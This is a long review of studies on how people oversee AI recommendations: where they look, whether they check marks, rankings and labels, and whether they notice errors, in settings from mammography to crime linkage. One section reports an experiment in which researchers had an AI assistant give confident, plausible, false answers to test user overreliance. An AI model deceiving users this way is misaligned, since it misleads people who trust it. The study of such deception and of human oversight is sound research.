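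Students learned rules for sorting simple line shapes into types A and B by colour, curve and proportions. In the main experiment, 51 of them saw pairs of shapes with a single label, presented as AI advice. The label could be right for both shapes, wrong for both or right for only one. The shapes flickered, usually a fraction of a second apart. Participants said which shape had flickered first, then judged whether the label was correct.

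People tend to notice a flicker sooner in whatever they are attending to, so the researchers could measure attention without tracking anyone's eyes. Their model has two quantities. Capacity (C) is the number of flickers a person can process per second, and weight (w) is the share of that capacity that one shape receives. The processing speeds of the two shapes are:

first shape: C × w

second shape: C × (1 − w)

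If both shapes flicker at once, the chance that a person reports the first shape equals the weight, w. A weight of 0.5 means neither shape has an advantage. If the first shape flickers about 17 milliseconds early, a person with a capacity of 107 and a weight of 0.5 should report it first about 80% of the time.

When the label was wrong for only one shape, that shape drew no extra attention. Its weight was 0.50, with a likely range of 0.49 to 0.51. Even participants who said they had focused on the shapes they were unsure about showed only a small tendency to do so.

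Wrong labels may have slowed people down slightly. Average capacity was 112 flickers per second when the label was right for both shapes and 106 when it was wrong for both, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. The size of the drop was not meaningfully related to how well people judged the labels.

Participants paid more attention to the easier shapes, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In an earlier experiment with 32 students and no AI labels, the harder shape in a mixed pair received a weight of 0.45, less than the easier one, and the main experiment showed the same pattern. Participants had only two or three seconds to answer, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on the shapes they could get right. The easier shapes were also blue and the harder ones red, and the blue may have stood out more from the grey background.

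On a quarter of the trials in the main experiment, participants could ask to see a shape again later instead of judging it immediately. Only 12 participants ever did, although a wary reviewer might use this option to delay a decision.

These results count against the idea that errors automatically attract attention, at least for people who have only just learned the task. The participants also knew that no AI had produced the labels. An expert who has seen thousands of mammograms might respond differently, but Peters and colleagues point out that someone who knew enough to recognise every mistake might not need the AI's help.

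### Checking a deceptive AI against the source

People might also check an answer because it seems implausible, even if they don't know the right one. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people questions about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. Each person answered three rounds of three questions.

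The assistant was helpful throughout for one group. For another, the researchers instructed it to give confident, plausible and wrong answers in the third round, and about nine in ten of its answers in that round were false. The table shows how people in these two groups reached their answers in the third round, leaving out less common routes such as watching the video first and then asking the AI.

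| Share of third-round answers | Short videos, helpful AI | Short videos, deceptive AI | Long videos, helpful AI | Long videos, deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI, then watched the relevant part | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Asked the AI, then opened a video but missed the relevant part | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Asked the AI only | 42.3% | 39.7% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Watched the relevant part only | 30.3% | 25.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

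For short videos, the deceptive AI raised the share of answers that people checked against the relevant part of the video from 7.9% to 15.7%. The group with the deceptive AI had checked only 7.3% and 8.8% of answers in the first two rounds, so the increase fits the view that false answers prompted suspicion.

The increase for long videos is less convincing. The group with the deceptive AI had already checked 13.3% of its answers in the first round, when the AI was still helpful, so its rate of 13.8% in the third round was hardly a change. However, more of the group opened a video in the third round without reaching the relevant part, which may mean they tried to check and gave up.

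When people turned to the deceptive AI before any video, they still usually answered without opening one, 69% of the time for short videos and 73% for long ones. Across all third-round answers in the deceptive-AI group, people relied on the AI alone 39.7% of the time for short videos and 51.3% for long ones.

When people had the deceptive AI and hadn't watched the relevant part, they got only about 20% of their answers right. When they had watched it, they were only 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people who had watched it and had no AI. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was helpful, deceptive or absent, so people who gave wrong answers mostly didn't suspect a problem.

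Completion times are consistent with at least some people becoming suspicious. In the third round, people with the helpful AI finished the short-video task about 15% faster than people without AI, while those with the deceptive AI were 1.5% slower. The researchers suggest that some people with the deceptive AI spent the extra time verifying answers.

Participants had reason to trust the assistant after two rounds of good answers, and Møller and colleagues say their findings reflect that earlier experience. Participants also had little reason to suspect an error from the questions themselves. For example, one question was about the age of a suspect in the Louvre robbery. Few people would know that he was 37, and another plausible age would have looked just as good.

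### From one recommendation to a list

In these three experiments, people judged one prescription, label or answer at a time. A physician who rejected the AI's prescription could go back to their own, and a person who doubted the assistant could watch the video. But a reviewer who rejects the first candidate on a list still has to find the match, and the flaw in that candidate may give no clue about which to open next.

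But people don't always work down a list in order. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2022) used webcams to track where 40 university students and staff looked on pages of search results. One page imitated Amazon's results for "smart phone". In a second version, the third product stood out because it had a higher price, more details and coloured sales tags.

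On the ordinary page, attention declined steadily from top to bottom. On the other page, people looked at the third product soonest and longest, and they gave the products above it less attention than the top products got on the ordinary page. The researchers found a similar effect on a page of academic papers, where the fourth item had an unusual picture and many "stars" from users. People fixated on that item most often and looked at it longest, but they reached it in roughly the usual order.

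This is good evidence that a conspicuous item can override rank, but not that people look for errors. The researchers made the third product stand out without making it wrong. They also used only one pair of pages for each type of search, so the effect could depend on those particular items.

Whether an item stands out may also be a poor guide to its quality. In a separate set of academic search results, Sarvi and colleagues identified papers with unusual citation counts. Judging by users' clicks, about 88% to 90% of these papers were irrelevant to the search, compared with 83% of all the papers in the top 20. A person who checked the unusual papers first would have found irrelevant results only slightly more often than by picking at random.

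A system can also draw attention to its own mistakes. During a colonoscopy, computer-aided detection software marks possible lesions on the video. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) reports that false marks attracted doctors' gaze in 48.6% of 140 cases in one dataset and 65.2% of 817 in another. In the first dataset, false marks typically lasted 33 milliseconds, but those that attracted a doctor's gaze usually held the doctor's attention for about a second.

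In the first dataset, the researchers also compared gaze with and without the software. The doctors' gaze fell closer to the marked spot when a false mark was visible than when they had no assistance, so the mark itself drew at least some of their attention. Someone with only the gaze record might mistake this effect for a sign that the doctors had sensed the software's errors.

### How people overseeing an AI grader chose what to check

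When people have many AI decisions to review, they may also plan their checks. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders received the AI's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, along with a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds per answer.

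Most of them started by regrading everything and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and realised they couldn't finish. When they discussed better approaches, all four groups wanted to check a smaller selection, such as answers with zero marks, full marks or unusual content, because they expected the AI to do worse on these.

Other approaches had less to do with uncertainty. One group wanted to find students who had failed because the AI marked them too harshly, which puts the checks where an error would do the most damage. Some participants preferred answers that were easy or fun to check.

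Regrading gives the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the AI's, much as the physicians had, but it saves no time. The shortcuts are faster but depend on a guess about where the AI goes wrong. Choosing to check answers the AI gave full marks also fits both views, because a grader who starts with them could be testing a suspicious result or simply starting at the top of the AI's ranking.

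The researchers didn't report how many grading errors each approach caught. Participants in three of the groups asked to see how confident the AI was in its marks, and one psychologist said they would start where its confidence was lowest, "where they need me most". This would work well if the AI's confidence were usually low when its marks were wrong. But a wrong mark given with high confidence would be among the last the grader checked, and with 15 seconds per answer they might never get to it.

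## Whether options and image regions the system did not favour are searched less

If reviewers mainly check what the system favoured, they should spend less time on options it ranked low and image regions it left unmarked than they would without the system, and miss more of the matches or tumours there. If they instead look where they are uncertain, they should search those options and regions for at least as long as they would without the system, and miss no more matches or tumours.

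The second prediction depends on what the reviewer believes about the system. A reviewer who thinks the system rarely overlooks a tumour won't feel very uncertain about an unmarked area, and so might skip it even if uncertainty guides their search. Reduced searching clearly supports the first view only when the reduction is larger than the system's record justifies.

### Crime analysts and a list of 20 offences

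Some direct evidence comes from the UK's National Crime Agency, where specialist analysts try to identify sexual offences committed by the same stranger. They start from one case, the index offence, and an AI tool ranks other offences by the probability of a link. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of six analysts over 16 sessions with real cases.

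The screen listed the 20 offences that the tool rated most likely to be linked. Each row had an identification number, a probability and five coloured cells. The cells showed how much the probability depended on similarity of method, distance, the time between the offences, the time of day and the victims' ages.

The identification number received the largest share of fixations. Analysts needed it to look the case up in another database, so they may have been copying it rather than weighing it. Distance and similarity of method came next, and the other three features received fewer fixations. The paper ranks distance above method for all sessions combined but method above distance in each session, which can't both be true.

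The analysts stopped looking at the probabilities further down the list but kept looking at the method and distance columns. The researchers saw the same pattern in individual sessions and analysts. This counts against the simplest form of the first view, since the analysts were still looking at evidence about offences the tool had ranked low.

However, the heat maps don't show how much time each rank received, and the eye tracker recorded nothing when an analyst turned to the other database. Woodhams and colleagues also don't report whether the analysts found the linked offences, although every list contained at least one. The study therefore provides some evidence about attention to lower-ranked options, but not about whether analysts missed linked offences.

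The analysts' clicks are a closer record of what they checked. They could open a grid that compared the offender's behaviour in the index offence with behaviour in other offences, without using the AI's predictions. They opened it 279 times, 260 of them to compare the index offence with only one other. In the third session, one analyst had the grid open for 11 seconds in total and another for 89 minutes.

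In seven sessions, an analyst opened the grid more than 20 times. The list had only 20 offences, so they must have returned to at least one they had already compared. The software recorded which offences they chose, so the log could be used to count how many checks went to the top-ranked offence and how many to offences not yet examined. The published results don't give this breakdown. The fingerprint experiments can't show which candidates examiners would have chosen to check, because they had to judge every one.

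One analyst asked for a way to grey out entries they had already considered so they could keep their place in the list, which suggests that this analyst, at least, worked down from the top. Analysts also told the researchers that they normally look at only some of the highest-ranked offences, and the tool's full rankings can run to millions of rows. An offence far down the ranking may therefore go unchecked because nobody scrolls to it, even if analysts divide their attention evenly among the first 20.

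### How a mark can end a search early

A tumour that the software didn't mark in a medical image is similar to an option that a system left off its list, except that the tumour is still on the screen for the reader to find.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) can cause early quitting. A bright mark catches the reader's eye, so they check that place first. Whether they find a tumour there or decide that the mark is a false alarm, they then search the rest of the image, but stop sooner than they would have without the mark and miss a tumour somewhere else. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) explain in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people remember poorly where they have already looked and can rarely check every item in turn, so they have to decide at some point that they have looked enough.

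Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested for such an effect in 2012 with an eye-tracking experiment modelled on computer-aided detection (CAD). According to Moher and colleagues, a red circle sometimes surrounded the target and sometimes something else. When the circle was in the wrong place, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. They also looked at less of the display when it had circles on it. However, they didn't respond faster, and some images had several circles, so the extra misses may not have come from ending the search early.

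For the 2024 experiment, Moher and colleagues analysed results from 163 people, most of them recruited online. Each image contained 12 faint, rotated letters behind a texture resembling breast tissue. A third of the images had one T and 11 Ls, and the rest had only Ls. Participants pressed one key if they saw a T and another if they didn't.

One group saw no circles. A second group saw a red circle in every image with a T, around the T in 75% of these images and around an L in the other 25%. For a third group, these proportions were reversed. Both groups with circles also saw one around an L in half the images without a T. The researchers told these two groups that the circles were sometimes wrong, but not how often.

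| | No circles | Circle usually on the T | Circle rarely on the T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T missed, circle on the T | – | 11% | 16% |
| T missed, circle on an L | – | 58% | 38% |
| T missed, all images with a T | 37% | 22% | 33% |
| Time to answer "no T", circle shown | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to answer "no T", no circle shown | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

The mostly accurate circles helped overall, cutting misses from 37% to 22%. But when one of them was in the wrong place, people missed 58% of the Ts, far more than with no circles. People also gave up about a second sooner when there was no T to find. The mostly inaccurate circles had neither drawback.

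On images with no circle, people who saw mostly accurate circles on other images were still about 0.85 seconds faster than the group without circles. A circle saved them another quarter of a second, so most of the time saved did not depend on seeing one. They seem to have learned to search less in general, and a little less again when there was a mark to check.

### Whether it made sense to stop

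Quitting early in this experiment was partly reasonable, because finding an L in the circle made it less likely that the image contained a T. Among 120 images, 40 contain a T. The mostly accurate circles surround the T in 30 of those and an L in the other ten. They also surround an L in 40 of the 80 images without a T. Someone who finds an L in the circle is therefore looking at one of 50 images, ten of which contain a T, so the chance that there is a T to find has dropped from 33% to 20%.

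With the mostly inaccurate circles, the same discovery raises the chance. It places the person in one of 70 images, 30 of which have a T elsewhere, or 43%. Moher and colleagues asked participants to estimate these chances at the end, and the average answers were 23.0% and 36.8%. (The paper gives the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all the images with a circle, including the ones where it surrounded the T.)

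Participants judged fairly well how much they could infer from a misplaced circle, and those with less reason to keep looking stopped sooner. This fits the view that people search where they expect to learn something. The results from the group with mostly inaccurate circles fit it less well. After ruling out the circled letter, this group had more reason to keep looking than people who saw no circles, yet they searched for about as long and missed about as many Ts. Their estimate of 36.8% was close to the 33% they would have started with, so perhaps they saw little reason to change how they searched.

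In an earlier experiment by Moher, the conspicuous item was never the target, so it gave no information about the rest of the display, but people still quit searching sooner and missed more targets. This is harder to explain as sensible behaviour. Moher and colleagues suggest that starting with a circled letter is a reasonable strategy, whereas the conspicuous item captured people's attention against their will. Early quitting may therefore have two causes, a judgement about where the target is likely to be and something closer to a reflex.

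### Cancers the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammogram cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with an AI system's prompts. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed, along with 26 that it found. In another 14 cases, the AI had raised a false alarm.

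For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The first view predicts this result for omission errors, and the readers were specialists rather than online volunteers.

The gaze data support the first view much less strongly. On those 14 cases, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half. A rate per second also can't show whether they looked at less of the breast. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the readers might equally have looked at a lesion and dismissed it as unimportant because the AI hadn't marked it.

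Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. In the 14 cases without cancer where the AI had marked something harmless, specificity (the share readers correctly did not recall) rose from 21% to 39% with AI. A general reluctance would produce both this change and the drop in recalls when the AI had missed a cancer, though it should also have made readers recall fewer of the 26 cancers that the AI did mark.

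Low scores may have reassured readers as well. The system showed any prompt with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two with AI. If readers took those scores as a sign that little was wrong, they probably took the lack of a prompt the same way.

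AuntMinnie also reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The difference could come from the images themselves, since a complicated mammogram is likely to get more prompts and would take longer to read anyway.

### Less of the breast searched, but fewer cancers missed

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared how radiologists read screening mammograms with and without AI support. Gommers's doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), includes the study and gives the results in detail. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, 75 of them with cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. The AI scored suspicious regions and put each examination into one of four risk categories.

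| | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Cancers recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Women without cancer correctly not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer looking at the cancers. They were also more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. The AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and all 12 radiologists improved.

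The results therefore supported the first view's prediction about looking, but not its prediction about misses. Searching less of the breast led to almost no extra misses because the AI had overlooked so little. Its AUC was 0.99, and it rated none of the 75 cancers as low risk.

The AI rated the four cancers it came closest to overlooking as intermediate risk. The 12 radiologists recalled these four in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. One was an ill-defined mass in a 50-year-old woman, whom eight radiologists recalled without AI and only four with it. These numbers are far too small to establish an effect, but the drop is in the same direction as the much larger one that Taib and colleagues found.

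With AI, the radiologists also spent less time on low-risk examinations (20.1 seconds, down from 25.1) and more on medium-high-risk ones (47.2 seconds, up from 36.7). The faster reading could not have caused them to miss a cancer in the experiment, since every low-risk examination was free of cancer. If the AI had mistaken a cancer for healthy tissue, that examination would have been in the group they read five seconds faster.

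Radiologists' fixations covered 7.5% of the breast before they switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. The marks may not have caused the drop, because someone who has already looked over an image would probably look at less of it the second time even without marks.

### More of the lung searched

In a pilot study of chest X-rays, boxes presented as AI output were associated with more searching. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 images, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. Boxes surrounded 96 of these lesions. Of the other 24 images with lesions, 12 had no box and 12 had a box only in the wrong place.

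For the 96 correctly boxed lesions, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds more on the image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung area. They seem to have found the lesion quickly and then searched more widely instead of stopping early.

The researchers left the unmarked lesions out of their main gaze analysis but scored whether the radiologists found them. The table shows how many lesions each radiologist found without boxes and then with them. The last row was calculated by subtraction from the study's totals.

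| Lesions found, without → with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct box (96 lesions) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| No box (12 lesions) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Wrong box elsewhere (12 lesions) | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the 24 unmarked lesions when reading without boxes, but only two when reading with them. The other two found slightly more with boxes than without. Averaged over the three, omission errors rose moderately with boxes, but Radiologist 2 accounted for the whole increase.

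Radiologist 2 agreed with the boxes, or with the lack of one, in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. On correctly boxed images, this radiologist was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds per image against more than 13 for each colleague, and covered the least of the lung. Yet even Radiologist 2 covered 53% of the lung with boxes and only 47% without. A reader who trusts the boxes can evidently search more when the box is right and still miss a lesion that has no box.

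### Why the studies disagree

The order of the sessions could explain some of the conflict over how much readers searched.

| | Gommers | Taib and colleagues | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Cases (with cancer or a lesion) | 150 (75) | 60 (40) | 180 (120) |
| Overlooked by the system | None rated low risk | 14 | 24 |
| First session | Without AI | Without AI | With boxes |
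| Session with less searching | Second (with AI) | Second (with AI), on missed cancers | Second (without boxes) |

In all three studies, the session with less searching came second. People who have seen an image before may search less of it, even weeks later, and none of the studies varied the order to rule this out. The radiologists in Gommers's study had particular reason to be quick, because they had already read the same examinations in three different orders in an earlier experiment, which supplied their unaided readings.

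Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain the mammogram results. It would have made radiologists faster on every kind of examination, but with AI they slowed down on the ones rated medium-high risk. Hall reports that Taib and colleagues found no change in fixations when the AI was right. There is no similar evidence against familiarity as the explanation for the chest X-ray results, where people may have searched more widely with boxes simply because they were seeing the images for the first time.

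Differences in how often the marks were right and what the readers knew about this may also matter. Matsumoto and colleagues told their radiologists that the system caught 80% of lesions, which gave them good reason to keep looking. The letter experiment suggests that people adjust to such rates even when nobody tells them what the rates are. This adjustment is a problem for oversight because a better system gives its reviewers less reason to look for what it missed.

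The strength of that reason depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Between half and two-thirds of the cases in the three medical studies contained a lesion, while Gommers reports that the Dutch screening programme found cancer in 0.72% of the women it screened in 2024. Suppose an AI system marks 90% of cancers and wrongly marks 10% of healthy women. If half of the women have cancer, one in ten unmarked women has it. If seven in every 1,000 have cancer, about one in 1,300 unmarked women does. A radiologist in routine screening could therefore go for weeks without finding cancer in an unmarked image, and may search such images even less than participants in the laboratory studies did.

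A letter-style search experiment by Russell and Kunar, which Moher and colleagues discuss, provides some evidence about rare targets. Most of its data came from sessions in which only 2% of images had a target. People gave up sooner when there was no mark than when a mark was on the wrong item. Moher and colleagues had found the reverse with their mostly accurate circles, and they suspect the difference comes from what people had learned about the marks. When targets are rare, the lack of a mark may lead people to stop.

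Experience doesn't seem to determine how AI affects readers. Taib's readers were highly experienced and still missed far more of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it. In Gommers's study, radiologists with less than ten years' experience gained as much from the AI as those with more. Individual habits, such as Radiologist 2's readiness to agree with the boxes, might matter more than years of practice, but a study of three people can't establish that.

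The studies agree more on misses than on searching when marked and unmarked targets are considered separately. Correct marks reduced misses in the letter experiment and for all three chest radiologists, and accuracy rose in the mammography study where the AI had overlooked almost nothing. Misses increased when a largely reliable system failed to mark a target, though not for two of the chest radiologists or for the group shown mostly inaccurate circles. This supports the first view's prediction about omission errors, at least for readers who have come to rely on the marks.

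It is less clear that people make those errors because they don't look. When radiologists didn't recall a woman who had cancer, Gommers classified the miss by how long they had fixated on the lesion. They never fixated on it in a search error, did so for up to one second in a recognition error, and did so for longer in a decision error. Without AI, there were 165 misses, of which 13% were search errors and 57% were decision errors. With AI, there were 115, of which 9% were search errors and 71% were decision errors. Searching more of the breast could have brought the radiologists' eyes to the cancer in only about ten of those 115 cases, because they had already looked at it in the rest.

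## Whether looking at a wrong recommendation leads people to notice the error

Gommers's radiologists had looked for more than a second at most of the cancers they missed. This suggests a third position, that reviewers often look at the right evidence and still accept the error. The other two views are based on the assumption that people who check a recommendation will notice if it's wrong. If the third position is right, changing where reviewers look would prevent only some of their mistakes.

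### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose the system's top-ranked fingerprint is wrong, and the clue is a ridge that ends in the candidate's print but splits in two in the mark from the crime scene. A reviewer who accepts the print may never have looked at that ridge, or may have looked at it without noticing the difference. Or they may have noticed the difference but decided that the system was probably right anyway, perhaps by attributing the mismatch to a smudge.

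| What went wrong | Gaze | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not looked at | No fixation on the ridge | Accepts the print and can't describe the ridge |
| Looked at but not taken in | Fixations on the ridge | Accepts the print and can't describe the difference |
| Taken in but outweighed | Fixations on the ridge | Describes the difference but accepts the print, though would reject it without the recommendation |

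Gaze alone can identify only the case where the reviewer never looked. The experimenter has to ask what the reviewer noticed to separate the other two cases, preferably before the reviewer forgets. The experimenter also needs a comparison without the recommendation, because some reviewers don't know that a split ridge matters and would make the same mistake either way.

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues drew a similar distinction in laboratory work on automated fault diagnosis. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Participants could test a diagnosis by calling up readings from the system, and the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information they viewed. Participants generally checked too little. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked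 especially little, but checking too little didn't always lead to an error.

Some people followed an aid's wrong diagnosis even after checking it thoroughly. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch concluded that people follow wrong diagnoses because they don't cross-check all the readings, discount readings that contradict the aid, or look at those readings too inattentively to see the contradiction.

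### Evidence that people saw but didn't use

Eye tracking can show whether people looked at the particular lines that contradict a recommendation, whereas a log of requested readings shows only what was on the screen. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 residents (doctors in specialist training). Each resident diagnosed 12 written cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six and wrong in six. The researchers presented the suggestions as a colleague's, so applying the results to AI advice is an inference.

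In one case, a 32-year-old woman having IVF had abdominal pain that was moving to the lower right. The correct diagnosis was ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary), but the suggestion was appendicitis. Two doctors had marked in advance which information pointed only to the correct diagnosis and which only to the wrong one. The residents saw the whole case and the suggestion on one screen and had no time limit.

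| Suggestion and final diagnosis | Cases | Time on evidence for the right diagnosis | Time on evidence for the wrong diagnosis | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right, diagnosis right | 64 | 4.0 s | 3.2 s | 69 s |
| Suggestion right, diagnosis wrong | 48 | 3.9 s | 3.4 s | 68 s |
| Suggestion wrong, diagnosis right | 22 | 6.3 s | 2.8 s | 86 s |
| Suggestion wrong, diagnosis wrong | 88 | 3.9 s | 2.5 s | 71 s |

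Residents were right in 57% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 20% when it was wrong. Those who failed to correct a wrong suggestion still looked at the evidence against it for an average of 3.9 seconds, about as long as residents who had received the right suggestion. Those who corrected it looked at that evidence for 2.4 seconds longer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005).

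It's harder to say what went wrong after the residents looked. Those who made a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion were 67% confident on average, the same as those who made a right diagnosis after a right suggestion. We might expect more doubt if they had noticed contradictory evidence and dismissed it, so they may have looked at the evidence without taking it in. However, the residents rated their confidence only after finishing all 12 cases, and nobody asked them which details they had noticed.

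Many residents may have lacked the knowledge to use what they read. Even when the suggestion was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis 43% of the time. The experiment also had no cases without a suggestion, so part of the gap between 57% and 20% could come from right suggestions helping residents rather than wrong ones misleading them.

We also don't know whether the longer look led to the right diagnosis. Staal and colleagues think it's more likely that residents who knew the disease also knew which details to look at. A resident who had already thought of ovarian torsion might also have looked again at the IVF treatment to confirm the idea. The total looking time doesn't show whether the longer look came before or after the diagnosis.

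The eye tracking was also fairly coarse. The researchers accepted calibration errors of up to 4 degrees, which is about 4 cm on a screen 60 cm away. An error that large could cause a look to be recorded on the wrong line of text, and it would tend to hide real differences between residents.

People seem to be much better at noticing errors when the evidence takes no special training to understand. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 54 people used passages of evidence to judge whether 12 claims were true or false. Each person judged four claims without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. The researchers compared how many fixations people made on the evidence, rather than how long they spent on it.

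| | No AI | Correct AI | Incorrect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78% | 77% | 82% |
| Fixations on the evidence | Most | Fewest | In between |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.56 | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Each answer was either true or false, so 82% accuracy on wrong recommendations means that participants rejected about four in five of them. They looked at the evidence more when the advice was wrong, and their answers to a separate question showed that they could often tell wrong advice from right.

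They also rejected 23% of the correct recommendations. If we count a rejected wrong recommendation as a hit, as in the earlier signal detection example, the group's sensitivity (d′) is 0.92 + 0.74, or about 1.65. The criterion is about −0.09, so participants hardly leaned towards accepting or rejecting the advice. They were more confident with advice than without it, even when the advice was wrong, so the AI seems to have affected their confidence more than their decisions.

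People also looked at the evidence less with correct advice than with no advice, but were about equally accurate either way. So looking less doesn't necessarily lead to more errors, at least when the advice is correct.

### Checks that end in acceptance

A reviewer can also check a wrong recommendation deliberately and still accept it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 56 medical students, residents and senior doctors judged whether chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with advice presented as an AI's. The advice was wrong for six of the X-rays, and the researchers didn't tell participants how often to expect errors.

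Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that named a part of the X-ray to inspect and the signs of fluid to look for there. The card gave no diagnosis or confidence score. The researchers call this a verifiable explanation because it directs people back to the image to check the advice.

Each group judged 168 X-rays with wrong advice. The published percentages imply the counts in the last two rows of the table.

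| When the advice was wrong | No evidence card | Evidence card available |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Gaze shifts between advice and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| Rejected after a recorded check | 29 of 48 (60%) | 42 of 63 (67%) |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 57 of 120 (48%) | 53 of 105 (50%) |

Participants were recorded as checking the advice if they zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Those who checked still accepted the wrong advice in 40% of cases without the card and 33% with it. They did better than those who didn't check, but people who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to check. Participants could also examine the X-ray carefully without zooming in, which wasn't recorded.

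The card was associated with about a fifth more time looking at the X-ray but only nine more rejections out of 168. Han and colleagues don't treat that small difference as evidence of better diagnosis. The share of time people spent on the image didn't change significantly, so the extra seconds reflect slower decisions overall rather than a shift of attention from the advice to the X-ray. People may also have looked longer partly because they were following the card's directions, whether or not they suspected an error.

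Both groups rejected wrong advice only slightly more often than they would have by tossing a coin. There was no unaided group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the advice misled participants or the X-rays were hard to read. The researchers also relied on labels from a public dataset to decide which advice was wrong. If any label was mistaken, a participant who checked carefully and sided with the AI would count as having missed an error.

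Participants in both groups looked longer when the advice was wrong than when it was right. The wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, so participants may have looked longer because they sensed an error or because those images took longer to read. The researchers could adjust for the second possibility only with a rough rating of difficulty. The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem because everyone saw the same images.

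### When the recommendation outweighs the evidence

A study of pharmacists provides better evidence that people follow wrong advice when they could have judged correctly on their own. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Lester, 2025) used webcams to record where 30 pharmacists looked. The pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo of the correct medicine, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it.

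The AI display marked the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line each with a tick or cross. Half the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions from the same trial. The accuracy figures in the table below combine its results for both displays, weighted by the number of bottles.

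| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Median time on the filled bottle | 0.81 s | 1.30 s |
| Median time on the reference photo | 0.41 s | 0.54 s |
| Right decisions | 96% | 83% |

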